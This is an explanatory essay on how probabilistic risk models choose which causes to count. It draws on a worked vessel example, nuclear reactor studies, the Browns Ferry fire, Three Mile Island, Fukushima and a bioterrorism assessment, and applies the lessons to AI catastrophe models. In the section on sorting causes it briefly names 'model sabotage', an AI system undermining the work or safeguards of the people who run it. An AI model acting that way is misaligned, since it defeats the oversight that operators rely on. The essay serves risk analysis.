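# Which Causes AI Catastrophe Models Count: Initiating Events, Misuse, Sabotage and Outside Causes

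## How risk models list causes, and what a missing cause does to the result

A quantitative risk model estimates how often a system will cause serious harm and how great the harm will be. Engineers developed such models for nuclear power stations and spacecraft, which have had too few disasters to calculate a rate from past ones. In probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), they break a disaster into steps (a pump breaks, the spare does not start, a valve sticks), estimate the chance of each step from whatever evidence they have, and combine the chances. Researchers now apply versions of PRA to catastrophes from artificial intelligence. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, count PRA among five traditions that feed this work. An obstacle, they write, is that nobody can yet specify and bound the ways in which general-purpose AI systems fail in open-ended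 surroundings, as engineers usually can for a reactor or an aircraft.

A risk model begins with a list of events that could start a disaster. If the estimate for a listed event is uncertain, the model can use a range, which then shows in the result. An event missing from the list has no estimate or range, so leaving it out doesn't make the result look any less certain.

### Risk as a set of scenarios

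Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, defined risk in the way that the nuclear industry and its American regulator came to use. They argued that anyone who asks about a risk is asking what can go wrong, how likely that is, and what the consequences would be. Each answer is a triplet of a scenario s, its probability p and its damage x, and the risk is the whole set of triplets, R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}. They disliked the common formula "probability times consequence" because it can give a rare disaster the same score as a frequent minor loss. From the full set, an analyst can draw a curve that shows, for each level of damage, the probability of damage at least that great. Because the probabilities are themselves uncertain, a band of curves is better than a single one.

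The categories on the list must not overlap, or the sum counts some disasters twice. The list should also be complete. The 1981 paper had no symbol for this, but later versions add a small subscript "c" after the closing bracket. *The Words of Risk Analysis* (Kaplan, 1997) explains that the "c" stands for "complete", meaning that the list includes all the possible scenarios, or at least all the important ones. Only the weaker reading is usable, because there is no natural end to the possible scenarios. But modellers can judge the importance only of scenarios they have already thought of, so the "c" states an aim and doesn't prove that the list meets it.

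Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, the American reactor assessment of 1975, questioned its risk total because any list of scenarios is finite. Kaplan and Garrick agreed with this criticism of the method and proposed adding a category, "other", for every scenario nobody had named, which would appear on a tree diagram as a catch-all branch. The modeller must then give this category a probability. There is always some evidence to use, because none of its scenarios has happened yet; any that had would be listed separately. The modeller can calculate a probability from that record using Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence.

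A clean record is weak evidence about the frequency of rare disasters. Suppose a system has operated for a hundred years without a disaster from an unlisted cause. If such disasters happened once in 20 years on average, the chance of a century without one would be below 1 per cent, so the modeller can largely rule out that frequency. If they happened once in 10,000 years, the chance would be 99 per cent. The record therefore barely helps the modeller distinguish once in 10,000 years from once in a million, and at such low frequencies the estimate for "other" causes depends almost entirely on what the modeller believed beforehand. A new technology has an even shorter record.

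### A small system and its two trees

For example, an electric pump might cool a vessel in which a chemical reaction gives off heat. If the pump stops, any one of three barriers can keep the vessel from bursting: a standby pump, a dosing unit that injects a chemical to halt the reaction, or a spring-loaded relief valve. The standby pump and the dosing unit run on mains electricity, but the valve needs no power.

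Kaplan advised analysts to start by writing down the planned course of events, here a vessel that stays cool. Every risk scenario departs from that course at some point, and the departure is called the initiating event. An event tree maps what can happen next. In this example, the main pump breaks down and the standby pump either starts or fails. If it fails, the dosing unit may work, and if that fails too, the valve may open. The tree has three safe ends, one for each barrier that could work, and a fourth where all three fail. The frequency of the fourth is the frequency of main pump breakdowns multiplied by each barrier's chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed.

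A fault tree runs the other way, from the disaster, called the top event, back to what would bring it about. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fault tree handbook* treats this as a deductive method. Gates join the causes. An AND gate's output occurs only if all its inputs occur, and if the inputs are independent, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. An OR gate's output occurs if any input does. For two independent inputs with probabilities p and q, the probability of that output is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q), which is very close to p + q when both are small.

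Analysts use the finished tree to find the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of events that suffice for the disaster. If pump breakdown is the only initiating event, the vessel has a single cut set with four members: the main pump breaks, the standby pump fails, the dosing unit fails and the valve sticks. Including a mains outage adds a second cut set with only two members, the outage and a stuck valve, because the outage stops the main pump and disables the standby pump and the dosing unit. An event that disables several barriers at once is a common cause, and it invalidates any calculation that treats those barriers as independent.

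Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, makes the same point about floods and earthquakes, which strike all the components of a system at once, so their failures are not independent. The problem is harder in AI risk models, where the steps are less tangible than physical parts such as pumps. Jackson and colleagues observe that most current models assume their parameters are independent, and that this assumption is rarely justified. The number of pairs that might be linked grows quickly, from ten in a model with five parameters to forty-five in a model with ten.

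### How analysts find initiating events, and how they sort them

Lists of causes usually start from past incidents. *Defining initiating events for purposes of probabilistic safety assessment* (1993), from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), traces how the lists for reactors grew. A 1975 study sorted transients (disturbances other than coolant leaks) into 20 categories for one main type of American reactor and 23 for the other. Three years later the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry body, reviewed the operating records of 42 reactors, found 1,459 events, and needed 37 and 41 categories to classify them. Near misses belong in the search too. Paté-Cornell gives the example of BP's well in the Gulf of Mexico, where several near misses came before the 2010 disaster and the crew was reassured because the well had not yet failed.

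The IAEA compiled about 300 records of initiating events from about 30 plant studies so that analysts could check their own lists against those for similar reactors. This catches events that one team overlooked but does little about events that all the teams overlooked.

Working back from the disaster relies less on the record. Kaplan described this as drawing the incoming tree to each bad end state. He also allowed for mixed methods, in which the analyst picks an intermediate state and draws trees in both directions. He passed on a technique from a Russian school of inventive problem-solving, whose practitioners ask how they would make something go wrong if they wanted to, rather than what could go wrong. Someone who asks this about the vessel will soon think of cutting the power, and then of jamming the valve. The technique is good for finding deliberate acts, but the resulting list will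 become outdated as adversaries adapt to defences.

The way an institution sorts causes can determine which ones it leaves out. The IAEA scheme of 1993 separates internal initiating events, which are hardware failures and operating errors, from hazards such as fire, flood and earthquake, which create extreme conditions for several plant systems at once. Hazards can start inside or outside the site. Loss of the electricity grid counts as an internal event even though most of the grid is outside the site. Neither definition mentions deliberate attack. The agency's current guide, *Development and Application of Level 1 Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (2024), belongs to a series on safety, and the agency publishes its security guidance in a separate series. The guide requires safety and security measures to fit together, but when different specialists handle breakdowns and attacks, the total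 can easily omit attacks without anyone having decided to exclude them.

For AI, a division into three classes is more useful. Internal failures begin within the system: equipment breaks, staff make mistakes, or the AI system itself acts against its instructions. External causes, such as an outage, a war or a supplier's error, begin outside it. Deliberate acts are committed by people, who may use an AI system to cause harm (misuse) or damage the system, its safeguards or its developer (sabotage). Model sabotage, researchers' term for an AI system undermining the work or safeguards of the people who run it, is harder to classify. It is internal by origin, but it can resemble an attack because it may undermine exactly the barrier that was needed.

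In *The Challenges (and Opportunities) Facing the Risk Sciences*, Garrick (2018) looked back on six decades in the field and named incompleteness as the most prominent criticism of risk assessment. He said analysts know how to do fuller assessments but too often skip them because regulations do not require them. He wanted external events listed with internal ones, and he also wanted to know something about sabotage and terrorist attacks.

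### The vessel with numbers

Suppose the main pump breaks down once a decade, or 0.1 times a year, and each of the three barriers fails one time in ten, independently of the others. Pump breakdowns then burst the vessel 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001 times a year. An outage happens 0.01 times a year and disables every barrier except the valve, which fails one time in ten. Sabotage happens 0.001 times a year, and the saboteur, who knows the plant, defeats all three barriers half the time.

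| Initiating event | Times a year | Chance that all barriers fail | Bursts a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal fault | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.0001 |
| Outage | 0.01 | 1 in 10 | 0.001 |
| Sabotage | 0.001 | 1 in 2 | 0.0005 |
| Total | 0.111 | | 0.0016 |

A model that includes only internal faults gives one burst in 10,000 years. Including the two omitted causes gives the correct rate of one in 625 years, which is sixteen times as high. Together, those two causes occur only about a ninth as often as internal faults, so an analyst who dropped the rarest events from the list would drop both. But they account for fifteen in sixteen bursts, because each also damages the barriers.

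A wide margin of error would not have helped either. If the analyst allows that the figure for internal faults could be wrong by a factor of ten either way, the range runs from 0.00001 to 0.001 bursts a year, and the true total is still above that range. For comparison, the IAEA reports that leaving out each plant's first year of operation lowered the estimated frequencies of initiating events by about 20 per cent. Refinements of that size matter, but they only adjust the estimates for events already on the list.

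The numbers for the vessel are invented, but real studies have left out causes too. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2014), an appendix to the National Research Council's inquiry into the Fukushima accident, describes Japanese plant studies that covered only internal events. The operator, TEPCO, had put the frequency of core damage at its two Fukushima plants at about one in a million per reactor-year at full power. It had considered a blackout, but it had studied each reactor separately and assumed that a neighbouring unit would supply power. After the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011, no neighbouring unit could supply power to Units 1, 2 and 3 at Fukushima Daiichi. The American committee learned most of this in conversation because none of the plant studies existed in English, so the details are second-hand. The accident does not show that TEPCO's figure was wrong for the events it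 covered, since pumps and valves might fail in the required combination only once in a million years. But the figure did not include external events such as earthquakes and tsunamis.

### When a missing cause must lower the estimate, and when it need not

Each initiating event has a yearly frequency, f, and a chance, c, that every barrier then fails. If the categories do not overlap, the total frequency of such failures is the sum of f × c over all initiating events. According to the IAEA, leaving out an event lowers the estimated frequency of core damage by that event's f × c. Since f × c cannot be negative, the estimate must be too low if the counted terms are right, the missing event can get through the barriers, and the sum is taken as the total for the system. This holds whatever the missing event is, but the size of the error depends on its f and c.

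Estimates of AI catastrophe sometimes use probabilities far larger than those for the vessel, which makes simple addition less accurate. If two independent causes each have a 30 per cent chance of occurring, the chance that at least one occurs is 51 per cent, not 60, because addition counts the cases where both occur twice. The second cause therefore raises the total by less than 30 percentage points, but including it cannot lower the total.

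The conditions do fail in practice, probably most often because the inputs are pessimistic. A cautious analyst might count only internal faults but set the chance of failure at one in four for each barrier. The result is 0.1 × ¼ × ¼ × ¼, or 0.00156 bursts a year, which is almost exactly the true total because the pessimistic barrier figures offset the missing causes. Slightly more pessimistic figures would have made the estimate too high, even with causes missing.

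Double counting also raises the estimate. A careless team could enter one outage twice, because loss of the grid may count as an internal event while the storm that caused it counts as an external hazard. The estimate would then be 0.0001 + 0.001 + 0.001 = 0.0021 bursts a year, about 30 per cent too high even with sabotage still missing. Leaving out a safeguard has the same effect. If operators would often notice the heat and shut off the feed in time, a tree that omits them overstates the risk. Jackson and colleagues argue that AI risk models can overstate or understate the risk if they ignore how attackers, targets, defences and AI systems interact.

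An estimate that leaves out some causes can still be sound within its model's scope, which is the set of initiating events and outcomes that the model's makers claim to cover. In the example, "Pump breakdowns will burst this vessel once in 10,000 years" is true whether or not sabotage is possible. But a reader may go wrong by comparing that figure with a limit meant for all causes, such as a rule that the vessel may burst at most once in 1,000 years. The vessel meets that limit if the reader counts only pump breakdowns, but exceeds it once all causes are included. Paté-Cornell asks that anyone who ignores a rare but grave event at least do so explicitly, which would let the reader see whether an estimate is meant to cover every cause or only some.

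### Levels, rankings and changes

Many users of a risk model care less about the total than about where to spend money. A list that omits causes can mislead them even when other errors happen to make the total correct. The IAEA notes that the choice of initiating events affects the importance of individual components as well as the overall frequency. We can compare four ways to improve the vessel, assuming that the saboteur's success rate stays at one half and that, on batteries, the standby pump and the dosing unit each fail in one outage out of ten.

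| Improvement | Fewer bursts a year, counting internal faults only | Fewer bursts a year, counting all three causes |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the standby pump's chance of failure | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
| Halve the relief valve's chance of failure | 0.00005 | 0.00055 |
| Put the standby pump and dosing unit on batteries | 0 | 0.00099 |
| Halve the frequency of sabotage | 0 | 0.00025 |

If the model counts only internal faults, improving the pump and improving the valve look equally worthwhile, and improving the batteries looks like a waste of money. If it includes all three causes, improving the batteries is by far the most valuable change, and improving the valve is worth eleven times as much as improving the pump. The cautious analyst with the one-in-four barriers would have reported nearly the right total but ranked the improvements as badly as the model that counts only internal faults.

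A model that omits some causes can still correctly estimate how much a modification changes the risk, provided the modification doesn't affect those causes. Both columns show the same change for the standby pump because the risk from outages and sabotage doesn't depend on it. The percentage change can still be misleading, because it depends on the total risk. The better pump removes half of the risk from internal faults but about 3 per cent of the whole.

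Kaplan and Garrick relied on something like this in their reply to the critics of 1975. They said the analysis of every option is incomplete, including the option of not building reactors, so incompleteness cannot by itself count for one option against another. That is logically correct, but the gaps need not be the same size. Suppose the owners of the vessel connect the standby pump and the dosing unit to a remote-control network, which halves each device's chance of failing but lets a saboteur succeed nine times in ten. Bursts from internal faults fall by three quarters, from 0.0001 to 0.000025 a year. Bursts from sabotage rise from 0.0005 to 0.0009 a year, and the total goes up by a fifth, but the short list shows the risk falling.

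Several AI risk models estimate uplift, the increase in an attacker's chance or scale of success that comes from using AI. An uplift estimate can be accurate even when the model's total risk is too low because it omits some causes, as long as AI doesn't change the risk from those causes. This is a strong assumption, since AI can open new lines of attack and shift the balance between attackers and defenders, as Jackson and colleagues note.

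## The 1975 Reactor Safety Study and the accidents it left out

Most later risk assessments of nuclear power stations follow the pattern of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which engineers usually call WASH-1400 after its report number. The US Atomic Energy Commission started the study in the summer of 1972, and the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took it over in January 1975. Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed about 60 people over three years, at a cost of about four million dollars. Commercial reactors of the types they studied had run for a combined total of about 200 years without melting any fuel, so the team could not use past accidents to estimate the risk.

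The Reactor Safety Study examined two plants in detail, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, which represented the two main types of American reactor. It then applied the results to the 100 reactors expected to be operating by about 1980.

### How the team built its list

Rasmussen's team began by locating all the radioactive material on a site. Nearly all of it was in the reactor core. The pool where used fuel waits for shipment held, on average, less than a twentieth as much. A large release required melted fuel, and fuel melts only if it produces heat faster than the plant removes it. The team concluded that this could happen in two broad ways. Cooling water could escape through a break, or another kind of disturbance, called a transient, could force the reactor to shut down, and the cooling systems could then fail to remove the heat still produced by radioactive decay.

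The Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives these frequencies for the main initiating events at Surry:

| Initiating event | Times per reactor-year |
|---|---|
| Pipe break more than 6 inches across | 0.0001 |
| Pipe break of 2 to 6 inches | 0.0003 |
| Pipe break of half an inch to 2 inches | 0.001 |
| Rupture of the reactor vessel | 0.0000001 |
| Failure of the valves between the high-pressure and low-pressure cooling systems | 0.000004 |
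| Transient that requires a shutdown | about 10 |
| Loss of the electricity grid (one of these transients) | 0.2 |

At first the team meant to rely on fault trees. These worked well for a single system but poorly for laying out accidents in which several safety systems affect one another. The team therefore borrowed the event tree from business, where analysts used it to follow the possible results of a decision. The team used event trees to lay out the accident sequences and fault trees to estimate the chance that each system in a sequence would fail. A typical fault tree contained about 300 basic component failures, which could combine in about 30,000 ways to disable one system.

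The Reactor Safety Study estimated how often a blackout at Surry would melt the core by multiplying three numbers. The grid fails 0.2 times per reactor-year, which also stops the main system for removing heat. The backup pumps then fail with a probability of 0.00015. In one case out of five, nobody restores the grid within about an hour, and the core melts. This sequence therefore occurs 0.2 × 0.00015 × 0.2, or 0.000006, times per reactor-year. In about half of these cases, power returns one to three hours after the failure, soon enough for other equipment to trap much of the radioactivity. The team took the frequency of grid failures and the chance of a quick recovery from operating experience.

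The study team also looked for shared equipment. Surry's two reactors shared a standby diesel generator that could serve only one of them when the grid failed, so the team raised the failure probability of the backup pumps.

### The results and their stated uncertainty

Adding the sequences together gave one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, or a one in 200 chance each year for 100 reactors. The team expected that most melts would not kill anyone outside the plant soon afterwards. They estimated the chance of an accident with 1,000 or more early deaths at one in 100 million per reactor-year, or one in a million per year for 100 reactors. They compared the latter figure with the chance of a meteor killing 1,000 people in an American population centre. The worst accident they calculated would cause 3,300 early deaths, with a probability of about one in a billion.

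The Reactor Safety Study gave uncertainty factors of 1/5 to 5 for its probabilities and 1/4 to 4 for the size of the consequences. Its estimate of the core-melt probability therefore ranged from one in 100,000 to one in 4,000 per reactor-year.

About 90 organisations and individuals sent some 1,800 pages of comments on the 1974 draft, and some asked about these ranges. The team replied in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Analysis of Comments on the Draft WASH-1400 Report* (1975) that it had started with the uncertainty in component failure rates and carried it through to the accident sequences by standard statistical methods. The resulting ranges reflected uncertainty about how often pumps, valves and pipes fail, but not about whether the study had left out any accidents.

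### "How do we know?"

One question in the executive summary, which is written as questions and answers, is how anyone could know that the study had included all accidents. The team answered that they had drawn on more than 20 years of work on possible reactor accidents and had added failures that nobody had analysed before. They said they had identified every significant source of radioactivity, knew that a large release required melted fuel, and understood the physical processes that could melt it. They conceded that there was "no way of proving" that they had considered every accident sequence, but they thought their systematic search made it unlikely that they had missed one that would significantly change the total.

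An earthquake or a saboteur must also overheat the fuel to cause a large release, so the study's list of end states was probably close to complete. This argument gives weaker support to the study's frequency estimates, because the probabilities in its trees came largely from equipment failures in ordinary service rather than in an earthquake or an attack.

In its reply to comments, the Reactor Safety Study team wrote that a "what if" question outside the event trees was not meaningful and needed no further consideration. A footnote limited this claim to failures that start inside the plant, so it did not cover external forces or sabotage.

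The team sorted accidents into categories by the size of the release. Hoping to account for some unknown causes, they then moved 10 per cent of each category's probability into the next larger category and 10 per cent into the next smaller one. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reports that this gave the team more confidence that common causes nobody had thought of would not change the results. The adjustment raised the probability of some large releases, in places by a factor of ten. But it only redistributed the probability of accidents already on the list, so it could not serve the same purpose as the "other" category that Kaplan and Garrick later proposed.

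### Earthquakes, floods and aircraft

The team considered external causes and concluded that they added almost nothing to the risk. Their treatment of earthquakes changed considerably between the draft and the final report. The draft relied on an inspection that found possible weaknesses in the earthquake design of about a tenth of the items checked, so the team gave each safety system a one-in-ten chance of failing in the strongest earthquake that the design rules required it to withstand. Seven organisations, including General Electric and the Union of Concerned Scientists, criticised the draft's treatment of earthquakes.

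In the final version, the team used newer research that raised the estimated frequency of such earthquakes by a factor of 20 to 50. They also judged the equipment much less likely to fail in one, which more than offset the increase in frequency. A draft paper by the engineer N. M. Newmark, dated September 1975, one month before the final report, implied that a safety system would fail in such an earthquake only about one time in a thousand.

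A core melt would generally require two systems to fail. The chance of both failing was one in a million (0.001 × 0.001) if the failures were independent, and one in a thousand if one always accompanied the other. The team had no precise information about how closely the failures were linked, so they used the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, about 3 in 100,000, with an uncertainty of a factor of 30 either way. After combining this with the frequency of earthquakes of various sizes, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimated one core melt from earthquakes in 10 million reactor-years, with a range from one in a million to one in 100 million. This was one five-hundredth of the total rate from other causes.

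The estimate was so low mainly because of Newmark's figure of one in a thousand, not because of the midpoint, though the midpoint looks arbitrary. When the team assumed that the two systems always failed together, the result for plants on firm ground rose only from 0.00000006 to 0.0000003 per reactor-year.

The team relied on design rules to deal with floods. Plants on rivers had to withstand a hypothetical flood that combined the worst known values of every contributing factor. At one site on the upper Mississippi, that flood had a flow of 365,000 cubic feet per second, compared with a recorded maximum of 47,000. The US Department of the Interior asked about even larger floods. The team replied that their probability seemed low but that the analyses so far were somewhat limited, and recommended a better statistical model. In three sentences on sea waves, the team concluded that the risk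 was negligible because designers of coastal plants had to allow for the largest waves they could expect.

The Reactor Safety Study estimated the chance of a potentially damaging aircraft crash at between one in a million and one in 100 million a year for most plants. The estimate was this low because most reactors were more than five miles from an airport, which makes an accidental crash less likely but doesn't stop a pilot from deliberately flying into the reactor.

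### The fire at Browns Ferry

In the 1974 draft, the team considered large electrical fires but did not calculate their contribution. They thought that a fire was relatively unlikely to start near important cables, that firefighters would limit it, and that the rules on separating equipment would prevent it from causing a large release.

On 22 March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to check for air leaks around cables and set fire to the foam that sealed the gap. The fire burned for about seven hours and damaged about 1,600 cables. It disabled the emergency core cooling systems of one reactor, and the operators kept the core covered with water from a pump meant for another purpose. The fire was a common cause of failure, because systems that appear on separate branches of a tree had cables running through the same space.

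The team then made what they called a somewhat conservative calculation of how close the fire had come to overheating the core. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reports that they added the sequence to the final study and that it did not significantly affect the results. Even if that calculation was sound, the timing casts some doubt on the claim of completeness. The team quantified the risk from fire only after a fire had nearly disabled a reactor's cooling, which happened seven months after the draft appeared.

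### Sabotage without a probability

Eight commenters asked the team to assess sabotage. The team examined it but left it out of the total because they could find no convincing way to estimate the probability of a deliberate attack on any target. They offered four reasons for reassurance: reactors are inherently difficult to sabotage, new security rules were coming into force, most other civil or industrial targets seemed far more vulnerable, and the consequences of sabotage would be no worse than the worst accident already in the study.

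The last of these points limits the damage from an attack but not its frequency. The study gave its worst accident a probability of about one in a billion per reactor-year because it required a large release, bad weather and an unlucky wind direction together, but an attacker might choose when to strike based on the weather. The study put the chance of any core melt at one in 200 a year across 100 reactors, so sabotage that caused one core melt in the country every 200 years would have doubled the total. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes the probability of successful sabotage as low, but once in 200 years is also low, and 200 reactor-years of experience could not rule it out.

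### Were the numbers too high or too low?

In 1977 the Commission asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. Its *Risk Assessment Review Group Report* (1978) praised the use of event trees and fault trees but found that the error bounds were generally greatly understated. The group could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, because it had found errors in both directions. Cautious assumptions and the omission of operators' ability to improvise during an accident tended to overstate the risk, while poor data and a weak treatment of common-cause failures could understate it. The group added that no set of trees can be mathematically complete. In January 1979 the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk estimate reliable.

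The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the electricity industry's research body, had already reviewed WASH-1400. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* found that the two reviews mostly agreed, but differed on the risk that a reactor would fail to shut down after a transient and on whether the study's risk estimates were too high or too low. The firm argued that the estimates could be too low by a factor of less than 4 at worst, and that the mean was most likely too high by a factor of 12. For core melts, these factors would put the true frequency no higher than about one in 5,000 reactor-years and most likely near one in 240,000.

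The firm agreed with Lewis that the error bounds were too narrow, and put the shortfall at a factor of 13. Its confidence about the direction deserves some caution, because Science Applications, Inc. had worked on the original study, analysing data and quantifying the trees. That does not make the argument wrong, but setting a firm limit on how optimistic the study could have been requires a limit on how much everything missing from the trees could add to the risk. Lewis's group thought nobody could supply that limit.

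### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, two months after the Commission's statement, pumps stopped supplying water to the steam generators at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve on the reactor's cooling system opened and then failed to close. The operators misread the instruments, thought the system contained too much water, and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, but the containment building held and little radioactivity escaped.

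This accident was well within the scope of WASH-1400. The stuck valve was in effect a small break, and Rasmussen's team had found that small breaks were the largest contributor to core melts at Surry. The team had also stressed that a core melt need not harm many people outside the plant. The study's trees were better at representing operators who forget a step than operators who turn down a working safety system.

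The Three Mile Island accident is only modest evidence about how often reactor cores melt. American plants of these types had run for roughly 400 reactor-years by then. At the study's central estimate of one melt in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one melt in that time was about 2 per cent. At the upper end of its range, one in 4,000, the chance was nearly 10 per cent. An early melt counts against the central estimate, but it could still have been bad luck. Three Mile Island's reactor also came from a different manufacturer than Surry's and had less water in its steam generators, which gave operators less time to react. Commenters on the study's draft had warned about extending results from two plants to 100.

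### Fire and earthquakes with numbers attached

In 1980, before better estimates of fire risk were available, the Commission adopted a rule requiring older plants to protect or separate the cables needed for a safe shutdown. During the 1980s, analysts began to include fires and earthquakes in full studies of individual plants. The Commission then studied Surry and Peach Bottom again in *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), which covered five plants. Its earthquake analysis used two competing sets of estimates of how often strong shaking occurs. The figures below are mean numbers of core-damage accidents per million reactor-years.

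| Cause | Surry | Peach Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Internal events | 40 | 4.5 |
| Fire | 11 | 20 |
| Earthquake, lower estimate | 25 | 3.1 |
| Earthquake, higher estimate | 120 | 77 |
| Fire and earthquake as a share of these causes | 47 to 77 per cent | 84 to 96 per cent |

The 1975 Reactor Safety Study gave an estimate for earthquakes of 0.1 per million reactor-years, with an upper limit of 1. All four of the later means are above that limit, and the highest is more than a thousand times the 1975 estimate. The comparison is a little unfair, because a small chance of very strong shaking pulls the means up, and the medians are much lower. But the claim that earthquakes contributed one part in 500 is hard to defend.

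The overall total held up far better. WASH-1400 gave 50 core melts per million reactor-years, with a range of 10 to 250 if the factor of five applies. The 1990 figures add up to 76 to 171 for Surry and 28 to 102 for Peach Bottom, all inside that range. This agreement is partly luck, because operators had changed their plants after Browns Ferry and Three Mile Island, and the estimate for internal events at Peach Bottom had become very small. The 1975 list was a much poorer guide to repairs. At Peach Bottom, it directed attention to causes that produced only 4 to 16 per cent of the later total, and gave almost no reason to spend money on separating cables or bracing equipment.

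In 1991 the Commission asked every American operator to search for weaknesses to fire, earthquakes, high winds and floods.

### Fukushima

The accident at Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011 closely resembled the blackout sequence that Rasmussen's team had calculated for Surry. The earthquake cut the site off from the grid, the operating reactors shut down, and the diesel generators started. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 metres high hit the site, which was prepared for a wave of about 6 metres. The water flooded generators, switchgear and batteries, and the cores of three reactors melted.

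The 1975 study's trees included both loss of the grid and failure of the backup power, so the study already covered this sequence. But its probabilities came from ordinary grid failures, in which the diesels usually start and grid power usually returns within the hour. A large tsunami makes grid loss, diesel failure and slow repair all more likely at once. At Fukushima, outside power took more than a week to return.

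Suppose a wave large enough to flood the backup equipment reaches a coastal plant once in 1,000 years, and a core melt follows almost every time. The wave would contribute about 0.001 core melts per reactor-year. The blackout sequence at Surry, with its independent diesel failures and quick repairs, contributed 0.000006. Adding the wave as an initiating event would make core melts from blackouts about 170 times as frequent, even if the trees included the same pumps and valves as before.

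Fukushima is a fair test of the team's reasoning about sea waves, though it can't show whether the 1975 American figure was right, because the team had studied two plants in Virginia and Pennsylvania. When a plant is designed for the largest wave anyone expects, the remaining risk from larger waves is negligible only if the expectation is sound. The team's answer to the Department of the Interior had a similar weakness. They granted that evacuation after a severe flood might be difficult, but expected that most people would already have left the flood plain because large floods give plenty of warning. The tsunami gave less than an hour's warning, and it damaged the roads and communications needed for evacuation.

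### Why sabotage went to a different department

Unlike fire and earthquakes, sabotage was never added to the total. In 1986 the Commission published safety goals for nuclear plants, which included limits on the added risk of death for people living nearby. The goals excluded sabotage, so a plant can meet them whatever its risk from attack. The Commission said there was no basis for measuring that risk, which was essentially the reason the Reactor Safety Study had given in 1975.

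The Commission manages that risk through security rules built around a design-basis threat. This is a description of the attackers whom a plant must be able to defeat, including their weapons, their training and any help from an insider. The published rule describes them in general terms, and the details are confidential. An engineer can use the description much as she would use a design-basis earthquake, by building defences that can withstand it without calculating how often it will occur. This suits an opponent who studies the defences and picks the weakest point, since past attacks say little about what he will do next. (Analysts have tried to estimate frequencies for deliberate acts, with results that the next case takes up.)

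A design-basis threat also covers only some attacks, and events have forced the Commission to revise which ones. In February 1993 a man drove a car through the gate at Three Mile Island and into the turbine building, and terrorists bombed the World Trade Center with a van. In 1994 the Commission added vehicle bombs to the threat. In 2007 it decided not to add airliner attacks and left that defence mainly to the government. Operators also do not have to defend their plants against an attack by an enemy state.

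Guards cannot protect every room in a plant equally, so the protected area inside the outer fence contains vital areas with stricter locks, alarms and access lists. Analysts choose the vital areas with the same kind of fault tree that safety engineers use, but they replace each component failure with the places from which an intruder could cause it. The minimal cut sets are then the smallest combinations of rooms an attacker would have to reach to cause the accident.

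The cooled vessel from the previous section can serve as an example. Suppose that both pumps are in one room, the dosing unit is in a second, the relief valve is on a platform, and the mains supply for the pumps and the dosing unit passes through a switch room. To burst the vessel, an attacker must jam the valve and also stop the other equipment, either from the switch room or by visiting both the pump room and the dosing room. The two cut sets are:

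- valve platform and switch room
- valve platform, pump room and dosing room

The analyst now looks for a group of rooms that includes at least one room from each cut set. The valve platform is enough by itself, and so is the switch room combined with either the pump room or the dosing room. If guards can reliably keep intruders out of every room in one of these groups, no route to the disaster remains, so the owner can choose the group that is cheapest to defend.

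The analyst doesn't need to know the probability of an attack and instead assumes that an intruder who reaches a room can disable everything in it. But the method depends on the safety engineers' knowledge of the plant. If their trees omit a cable that runs through an unlocked corridor, as the separate branches for Browns Ferry's cooling systems might have, the security plan will leave that corridor unlocked.

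## The US bioterrorism risk assessment: an adversary inside an event tree

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) used an event tree to estimate the risk of deliberate attacks, which the nuclear regulator had left out of its totals. A 2004 presidential directive required DHS to assess the threat from biological weapons every two years. DHS completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment on 31 January 2006 and, as the National Research Council reports, published the documentation that October. DHS took its method from nuclear safety and cited *Severe Accident Risks*, the 1990 study of five reactors, as a source.

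The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed the assessment at DHS's request. In its September 2008 report, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment: A Call for Change*, the council's committee advised against using the assessment for any decision until DHS had corrected it. The main dispute was whether experts can usefully assign probabilities to an intelligent opponent's actions.

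### How the model worked

The assessment covered 28 biological agents from a list kept by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Officials wanted to know which agents deserved the most spending on defence, so the main product was a ranking. According to the National Research Council's *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, a chapter of the review, the event tree had 17 stages in chronological order. The first stage had four possible frequencies of attempted attacks, the second had eight kinds of target, and the third had the 28 agents. Later stages covered the attackers' preparations, the government's chances to stop them, and the response. The tree did not include attacks that used more than one agent.

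The tree represented every choice by an attacker or a defender as a random event with a probability. It therefore treated a decision to attack in the same way that a reactor study treats a broken pipe. The committee found that most of the experts who supplied the probabilities worked for the Battelle Memorial Institute, a research contractor, while DHS said that the judgements about attackers came from the intelligence agencies.

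Where the experts were uncertain, they gave a range. A computer drew 500 sets of probabilities from these ranges and solved the tree for each set. The smallest tree for a single agent had 1,184 scenarios and the largest had 192,928. Even assuming that attackers had chosen that agent, a typical scenario had a probability of about one in 10 billion and might cause tens of thousands of deaths. The risk from an agent was each scenario's probability multiplied by its deaths, summed over all the agent's scenarios.

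The ranking also depended on which agents the experts expected attackers to choose. They put about 80 per cent of the probability on three of the 28 agents. The committee wanted DHS to print these probabilities beside the results so that readers could judge them.

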